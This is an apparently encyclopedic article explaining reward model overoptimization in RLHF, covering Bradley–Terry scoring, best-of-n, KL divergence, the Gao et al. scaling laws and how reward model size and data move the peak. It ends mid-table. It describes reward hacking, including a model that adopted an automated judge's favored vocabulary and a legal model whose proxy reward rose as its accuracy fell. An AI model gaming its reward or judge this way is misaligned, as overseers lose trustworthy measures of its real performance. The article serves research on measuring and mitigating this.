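# Reward Model Overoptimization and the Gap Between Proxy and Gold Reward

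## What is reward model overoptimization?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in machine learning in which a system's score on a learned measure of quality keeps rising while the quality itself falls. It arises chiefly in training language models. Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The reward model only approximates what people want, so although mild optimization against it usually improves the answers, optimizing past some point often makes them worse even as the score keeps rising.

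Reward model overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Practitioners had run into it many times before anyone measured it carefully. Most later work starts from the definition and measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

### From comparisons to a score

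The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. Researchers call the model being optimized the policy, which in reinforcement learning means whatever maps a situation to an action. Here, it maps a prompt to a response.

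The preferences come as pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such verdicts into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to infer the strength of sports teams from match results. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

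Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88 percent. The model therefore allows for some label noise, with annotators sometimes picking the worse response, most often when the two scores are close.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Training makes the observed verdicts as probable as possible by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over all the comparisons. For a single comparison, the penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

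### Optimizing against the score

The proxy reward is the score that the reward model assigns. Developers can raise it in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses to a prompt, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but amounts to a new policy, because it returns responses with different probabilities than a single draw would. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

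Either way, the policy moves away from its starting point, the reference policy. Researchers measure how far it has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of each response's probability under the optimized policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy, and average the differences over responses sampled from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the optimized policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely give. For example, a policy that always returns a response to which the reference policy gave a one-in-fifty chance has a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats. Because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues plot their results against its square root, the distance d.

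Developers commonly penalize straying from the reference policy by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use an equivalent framing, maximizing the expected proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below a limit K.

This procedure doesn't measure true quality. To study how true quality changes, an experimenter needs a stand-in for it, which can be a stronger fixed model, a panel of judges, or people. The stand-in's score is the gold reward, and the proxy–gold gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, once both are on a common scale.

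### A worked example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and the true quality of each is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is a weighted average, with weight 0.6 on true quality and 0.4 on a spurious feature that the reward model credits by mistake. The third response is rare and scores high on that feature.

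| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

By ordinary standards, this is a good reward model. On the reference policy's outputs, its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, and when two draws differ, it ranks them correctly 92 percent of the time. It seriously misjudges only one response, which the policy produces once in fifty draws.

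Now apply best-of-n. Response 2 has the lowest proxy score, so it survives only if all n draws are response 2, which happens with probability 0.49ⁿ. Response 3 has the highest, so it wins whenever it appears at all, with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Response 1 takes the remaining 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Weighting the true qualities and the proxy scores by these probabilities gives

expected true quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

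expected proxy score = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | Returns response 1 | Returns response 2 | Returns response 3 | True quality | Proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0.552 | 0 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 0.808 | 0.587 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.844 | 0.613 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 84.7% | 0.3% | 14.9% | 0.824 | 0.623 | 0.75 |
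| 19 | 68.1% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 0.741 | 0.626 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.466 | 0.637 | 3.10 |

True quality rises, peaks at n = 4 and then falls. A few draws nearly eliminate the chance of selecting the mediocre response 2, which is 0.49ⁿ and so roughly halves with each extra draw. The chance of drawing the bad response 3 grows by only about two percentage points per draw at first, but it keeps growing after the benefit of avoiding response 2 has run out. From n = 19 onward, the selected response is worse on average than a single random draw. The proxy score doesn't reveal this decline, since it rises by 0.024 between n = 4 and n = 100 while true quality falls by 0.378.

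Gans focuses on RL with a KL penalty. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(proxy score / λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. As λ shrinks, true quality rises from 0.743 under the reference policy to about 0.86 when λ is near 0.035, then falls to about 0.55 when λ is 0.005. As λ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on response 3, and true quality falls to 0.4.

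### Strict and loose senses of the term

In the strict sense, overoptimization is the regime in which more optimization raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. In the example, this is everything past n = 4. Aouad and colleagues define it this way when they review the literature. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) turns the definition into a test for any two successive points in a run, which checks whether the proxy went up and independently assessed performance went down.

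Many authors define overoptimization less strictly. The abstract of Aouad and colleagues' own paper describes performance that may "plateau or degrade", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lets true preference either saturate or decrease. Others judge overoptimization by the widening of the proxy–gold gap. Gao and colleagues do so themselves when they compare policies of different sizes, taking the gap as one indication of how far a policy has exploited the proxy.

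One training run can fit both usages. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed during RL while its true reward stayed near zero, and calls the growing gap over-optimisation. The model's accuracy also fell, from 50 to 33 percent on 84 held-out questions between training steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. After the full run, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had answered incorrectly. Its answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

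The strict sense has the practical advantage of not depending on units. A large gap between proxy and true quality can be harmless. If a proxy equals true quality plus 0.3 for every response, it still ranks all responses perfectly, and Wahi notes that best-of-n under such a proxy cannot systematically lower true quality, however large n becomes.

The three-response example has the opposite problem. Its raw gap is −0.19 at n = 1 and −0.23 at n = 4, which would suggest that the proxy underrates the policy. Setting both scores to zero at the reference policy removes the offset, and the gap becomes −0.04 at n = 4 and +0.36 at n = 100. These figures still depend on how widely the proxy's scores are spread. Multiplying every proxy score by three changes the gap at n = 4 to +0.08, though best-of-n would make the same choices. Such rescaling doesn't change whether a score rises or falls. To make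 gaps comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the reference policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a standard spread, and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's degree of confidence on held-out comparisons. Gaps from experiments that skip these steps are hard to interpret.

### Reward hacking and overfitting

Reward hacking is a broader term than overoptimization and covers any case in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Gao and colleagues regard overoptimization of reward models as a special case of reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classifies it the same way, though some authors use the two terms interchangeably. Wahi describes a case of reward hacking that is not overoptimization in the strict sense, because nothing got worse. A revised prompt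 led a model to adopt the vocabulary that an automated judge favored, and its pass rate on one criterion rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the precision with which it identified defects did not change. An exploit can also be present before any optimization begins. Neither term implies intent. Best-of-n has no representation of the reward model's mistakes, but it can find them simply by keeping the highest-scoring output.

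Overoptimization is more closely related to overfitting than it may seem. Lambert distinguishes them by what the two diverging curves measure. An overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, though the task is the same. An overoptimized policy may get equally high reward-model scores on new prompts because it has become better at earning them in general, but the reward model was never quite the right target. Gao and colleagues note that one can also treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

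### Why people make an expensive yardstick

Finding the peak by asking people to judge the policy's responses at each stage of optimization takes many judgments. Between n = 4 and n = 8 in the worked example, the share of acceptable responses falls from 84.4 to 82.4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 percent significance level, an experimenter would need about 5,700 yes-or-no judgments at each of the two settings. Tracing the whole curve takes many more points, and learning how it changes with, say, the size of the reward model means tracing it again for every size. Gao and colleagues give this expense as the reason the effect had not been carefully measured, and they replaced the people with a large fixed reward model whose judgments were cheap enough to collect all along the curve.

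## What curve does true quality follow under optimization?

With a fixed reward model standing in for human judges, Gao and colleagues could follow the gold reward through the whole course of optimization. They found that two short formulas describe it well. For best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward at distance d from the reference policy is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for RL it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

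R is zero at the reference policy, where optimization starts, so a positive value means the policy has improved. Gao and colleagues fit the constants α and β to the data of each experiment, and their values change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Multiplied out, both formulas contain a term αd, which grows in proportion to distance, and a β term, which is subtracted and eventually grows faster. The curve therefore rises, peaks and falls. At large enough distances it drops below zero, where the optimized policy is worse than the reference policy.

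### Replacing the annotators

Gao and colleagues copied the training setup of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used InstructGPT's reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, as the gold standard. It has 6 billion parameters (learned numerical weights). They then used its labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out two even smaller ones that barely beat chance.

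The policy was also a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that the researchers had first trained on human-written demonstrations. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of its responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and held back 10 percent to check the proxies. The label always preferred the response with the higher gold score, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier.

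The researchers had to rescale the proxies because deterministic labels don't record how confident the judge was. They did this after the runs, so it didn't affect which responses best-of-n selected.

One riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows both overoptimization and a weakness of the setup. Of 10 responses, the highest-scoring under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model gave the pothole answer a higher reward than the sponge, which is the riddle's traditional answer. It is more accurate than the proxies but still makes mistakes, and the experiment counts those mistakes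 as true quality.

The gold reward in this example also fell and then recovered. Gold reward is often this erratic on a single question, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

### Reading every n from one set of samples

Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n with a method from *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that browses the web. The method is more efficient than running best-of-1,000 many times and averaging the winners' gold rewards, because each of those runs uses 1,000 responses to produce one number and provides no estimate for n = 500.

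The experimenter draws N responses to a prompt once, where N is at least the largest n of interest, and ranks them by proxy reward from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). The method then considers every possible group of n responses among the N. The response at rank i wins a group exactly when the group contains it and all the other n − 1 members rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) groups. The estimate is the average gold reward with these fractions as weights:

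estimate for n = sum over i from n to N of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × (gold reward at rank i).

Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The proxy ranks the first three correctly but overrates the last.

| n | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.3 | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.45 |
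| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Four samples are enough to show true quality rising and then falling. The estimate is unbiased because every group of n samples is a fair best-of-n trial. It is least precise at n = N, the right-hand end of the curve, where there is only one group and each prompt contributes a single response.

The method has since become common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it, as do Aouad and colleagues, who sample up to 8,192 responses per prompt. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, extends it to handle ties by giving images with equal scores their average verdict.

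### From n to distance

To place best-of-n on the same axis as RL, Gao and colleagues needed its KL divergence from the reference policy. They used a formula from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020):

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy can be derived from each response's rank u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

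OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives a rougher way to estimate how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy. Best-of-n roughly samples from the top 1/n of the distribution, and restricting a policy to a set of outputs that has probability 1/n moves it log n nats away. The exact distance is nearly 1 nat lower when n is large. Both figures grow very slowly with n. Best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-60,000 is only 10.0.

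The derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most always return the better one, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is smaller in Gans's three-response example, where the true KL divergence at n = 100 is 3.10 nats and the formula gives 3.62.

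The formula for best-of-n's distance from the reference policy is close for long responses, because any exact wording is so improbable that samples hardly ever repeat. It is less reliable for prompts with short, obvious answers, especially at very large n. This matters little for the best-of-n curve itself, because the plotted distance depends only on n, so the curve can be read as a function of n. It matters more in comparisons with RL, where the formula can overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the reference policy.

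### Why the gain starts out proportional to distance

Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence, partly because *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward rises roughly in proportion to d during RL. Aouad and colleagues later proved a result that helps explain why. If the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd.

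The proof needs only a standard inequality relating two distributions, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Best-of-n with a perfect reward model comes close to this ceiling. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the ceiling at that distance is 3.44. With an imperfect reward model, the gain is smaller from the start, and the β term subtracts more from it as d grows. The theorem accounts for the early rise in proportion to d, but it gives only an upper bound on the gain, so it does not explain why the gold reward falls.

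### Where the peaks lie

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/2β, and substituting that distance into the formula gives a height of α²/4β. (A caption in Gao and colleagues' paper describes α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For RL, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). There, α − β log d equals β, so the peak height is β times the distance.

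| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Invented coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak with those coefficients | d = 2.5, height 1.25 | d = 4.5, height 1.79 |
| Gain gone with those coefficients | d = 5 | d = 12.2 |

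The coefficients in the table are made up for illustration. They put the best-of-n peak at 2.5² = 6.25 nats, which takes an n of about 1,400, and the RL peak at about 20 nats, which best-of-n would need about 1.4 billion draws to reach. β multiplies d in one formula and log d in the other, so the two sets of coefficients are not comparable, and the example does not show which method is better.

In terms of the KL divergence, the best-of-n formula is R = α√KL − β × KL. For large n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats. Each increase therefore adds about the same amount of harm (β × KL) but less benefit (α√KL) than the one before. With the invented coefficients, going from n = 10 to n = 100 adds 0.72 to the benefit and 0.44 to the harm, a net gain of 0.27. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 0.38 to the benefit and 0.46 to the harm, a net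 loss of 0.08.

The best-of-n curve is also nearly flat around its peak. In the invented example, the gold reward stays within 10 percent of its maximum for n from about 50 to about 137,000.

The RL peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β by an eighth, from 0.40 to 0.35, moves the RL peak from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and raises its KL divergence from 20 to 41 nats. The same proportional change moves the best-of-n peak only from d = 2.5 to d = 2.9. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore produce a large error in the predicted stopping point of an RL run.

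### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying candidates on the curves they had collected, so a good fit to those curves is only modest evidence. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They settled on it when their data ended at n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold rewards accurately.

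The test increased n sixtyfold, but the formula uses distance, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30 percent. The test was still a real success, because other formulas that fit the original range equally well could have made wrong predictions over the new one.

The evidence for the RL formula is weaker. The researchers fit it to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the complete curves when they chose it. A later comparison also suggests that the logarithm is hard to distinguish from the alternatives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits several curves to policies trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The RL formula had half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, did about as well.

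The rise and fall of true quality is better supported than either formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

Neither formula can hold at every distance d, because both fall without limit as d grows, while real quality often has a floor, such as 0.4 in Gans's example. If the response that a reward model scores highest is mediocre, extreme optimization should produce a mediocre policy, and quality should stop falling.

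### The proxy score and the start of the RL curve

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. A straight line fit the best-of-n results poorly because the curve, though nearly linear in d, bends slightly downward. Fitting the gold reward formulas to the proxy reward gave much smaller values of β, as expected for a score that keeps rising. When extended to larger distances, these fits underestimated the proxy reward for both methods.

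Because of this failure, the formulas cannot reliably forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given distance. The forecast requires both curves, and only the gold curve has a reliable formula.

The RL formula has a different problem at the start of the curve. Its slope, α − β − β log d, becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which would imply that the policy initially improves at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails near the origin.

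A ceiling proved by Aouad and colleagues shows roughly where the formula fails. If the gold rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than 1.41d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With the invented RL coefficients, the formula exceeds that limit at every distance below about 0.36. This range covers only the first 0.13 nats, less than 1 percent of the KL divergence at the peak.

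Gao and colleagues tried two ways to make the slope at the origin finite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a slope of α there, but it made the formula's predictions at larger distances substantially worse. They could have replaced the 1 with a fitted constant, but that would have added a third parameter. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which has a finite slope at the origin but also needs a third parameter, γ. The best fits had small values of γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d and the power law is almost the same as the logarithmic formula, so they kept the simpler logarithmic formula.

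The power law also connects the two formulas, since it is exactly the best-of-n formula at γ = 1 and approaches the RL formula as γ shrinks toward zero. The two methods thus differ in how quickly the harm accelerates with distance. It accelerates more slowly in RL, where each further unit of distance adds only slightly more harm than the one before.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so it stays close to that policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each RL update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so the changes accumulate, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number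 of updates.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, had earlier found the same imbalance with human judges. Labelers judged best-of-n and RL policies about equally good when the two had the same average proxy reward, though the paper doesn't show the data for this. The final RL policies were 14 and 18 nats from the supervised model that both methods started from, while even best-of-512 was only 5.2 nats away.

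When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against distance, the curves for RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. This makes sense if the true quality gained per point of proxy reward depends more on the reward model's errors than on the optimization method. RL still needed a larger increase in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher.

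KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods because it captures how much the policy's outputs have changed, whether or not the changes have anything to do with quality. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always say "Sure". This adds 0.69 nats and improves nothing. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than the total KL from best-of-1,000 sampling. Now suppose the policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and training raises this to 99 percent. That adds only 0.64 nats, slightly less than the single change of wording.

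Gao and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, while some very small, targeted changes transform its behavior. RL without a KL penalty does nothing to discourage the first kind. Best-of-n selects responses only by their proxy reward, so it adds little KL divergence that doesn't affect reward. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than RL with a KL penalty did.

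OpenAI wrote in its 2022 post that "not all nats are equal." Best-of-n uses fewer nats for a given improvement, but RL takes less computation once the distances are large. In settings such as summarization, RL had typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n needs an n of about 60,000 to go that far.

KL divergence remains useful for comparing policies trained by a single method, because it orders them and gives clean trends. Gao and colleagues said in an online discussion of the paper that they chose it mainly because earlier work had used it to measure optimization by RL. They expected the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of their variety, to give similar but noisier trends.

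### Why a KL penalty acted like stopping early

Since overoptimization is associated with distance from the reference policy, the KL penalty seems like a natural safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust its weight during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The weight has a large effect on how far a run moves from the reference policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, three runs with the same reward model and starting policy used weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats away, respectively.

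Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. The gold reward curves coincided, so a penalized policy had no higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same distance. A stronger penalty only made the run settle earlier on the shared curve. The researchers could have reached the same point by training without a penalty and stopping at that distance, so they describe the effect as equivalent to early stopping.

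The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given distance. In theory it should, because the exact solution to the penalized problem is the policy with the highest proxy reward for its KL divergence. But the penalty did not raise the gold reward at those distances, so it widened the proxy–gold gap. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments.

A reader in the online discussion pointed out a puzzling consequence. Runs with and without the penalty must have produced different policies, since their proxy rewards differed, yet their gold rewards were the same. The reader added that this could not hold for every reward model. If the proxy were nearly perfect, a higher proxy reward at the same distance would have to mean a higher gold reward too. Gao and colleagues replied that runs with a stronger penalty take many more training steps to cover the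 same distance, and guessed that the extra steps give the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model. If so, the effect might vanish once reward models become good enough.

They also trust this result less than the others in the paper. The gold curves had coincided in other environments too, but not under some other training settings. The experiment shows only that a KL penalty can fail to improve on early stopping.

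The RL algorithm further complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This is a kind of penalty, so even the runs labeled as having no penalty had one. It indirectly makes the distance from the original reference policy grow much more slowly, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty did. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

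## What moves the peak?

In both formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, α and β alone set the height of the gold reward's peak and its distance from the reference policy. Larger reward models and more preference data usually raise the peak. The effects of label noise and policy size are harder to determine and depend more on the experimental setup.

### Reward model size

Gao and colleagues first changed only the size of the proxy reward model, keeping the policy and the training data fixed. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size. For RL, one value of α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling steadily as the reward model grew.

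With α held constant, the RL formula gives every reward model the same gold reward, α, at d = 1, where log d is zero. The fitted curves therefore all meet 1 nat from the reference policy and spread apart after it. In this fit, a larger reward model hardly changes the early improvement but makes it last longer. With the invented RL coefficients used earlier, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 would move the peak from 20 nats to 7.4.

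The coefficients change so regularly with reward model size that Gao and colleagues could use them to predict the peak gold reward for each size. But parameter count probably stands in for something broader. As Coste and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so a larger reward model has also been pretrained with more compute.

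Coste and colleagues found a similar trend with openly available models, using proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy improved more slowly against the largest proxy, so they doubled its RL run from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. If they had compared all the proxies after 3,000 steps, they could have mistaken slow optimization for resistance to overoptimization.

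Making the reward model larger can still help when it is already larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their reward models were language models that judged which of two stories was better. The policies learned from these judgments through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one without needing a numerical score. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories.

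Answer-Only judges gave a verdict immediately, while Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best Answer-Only judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Among Thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion one, 1507 against 1451. A lead of that size means winning about 58 percent of comparisons, and each setting had only one training run, so the difference could easily be chance.

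### The first few thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model with 12 million parameters. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing, whatever their size. A model that always gives even odds has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Gao and colleagues suspected that the small datasets provided too few training steps, so they trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss only fell to 0.684, and the gold reward after optimization did not change, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training steps.

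Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models did not cross the threshold much earlier. The result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and they say it may be an artifact of their setup.

### A law for the height of the peak

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias asked how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In the paper already cited for its ceiling on gains, Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

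√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, or KL budget.

Their theory treats training as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs, which the experimenter picks without knowing the rewards. The policy then uses the verdicts to choose a suitable response, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that has no information about the rewards. Its average gain over μ cannot exceed

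σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof establishes two upper limits, and the lower one applies. The first is the σ√(2K) limit described above, which comes from the KL budget alone. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so the expected reward of a response outside the comparisons is just μ. The policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable response among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of them are suitable.

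Let Z be that best response's lead over μ, or zero if no such response beats μ. The proof then takes three steps, for any t > 0:

1. The largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × lead) over the suitable responses in the comparisons.
2. For a normal distribution, exp(t × lead) averages exp(t²σ²/2), so exp(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).
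3. The average of exp(tZ) is at least exp(t × the average of Z). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that Z averages at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This last bound has the same form as the one behind the KL ceiling, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The logarithm appears because the best of n normal draws improves very slowly as n increases.

Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that nearly attains the ceiling. They choose √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals the complete ranking. The policy then draws as many suitable responses from this set as its KL budget allows and returns the best. When K and M are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). The logarithm of √(2M) is about half that of M, so the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

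The theorem concerns only the height of the peak, not the fall after it. In the construction, the proxy reward of a response is its expected gold reward given all the verdicts. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so raising the proxy reward cannot lower the gold reward, and the gain levels off instead of declining. Overoptimization in the strict sense requires a reward model that uses its data less well than this ideal one.

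### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 user prompts from LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter policy write 600 responses to each, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They enlarged the training set by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest set, with 600 comparisons, therefore covered two prompts, and the largest, with 300,000, covered all 1,000.

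They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses with the exponential formula from Gans's example. This stands in for RL with a KL penalty without training a policy.

For each series of ten proxies, the peak gold reward was fitted with a + b × f(M), using four choices of f. The table gives the share of variance each fit explains (R²).

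| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
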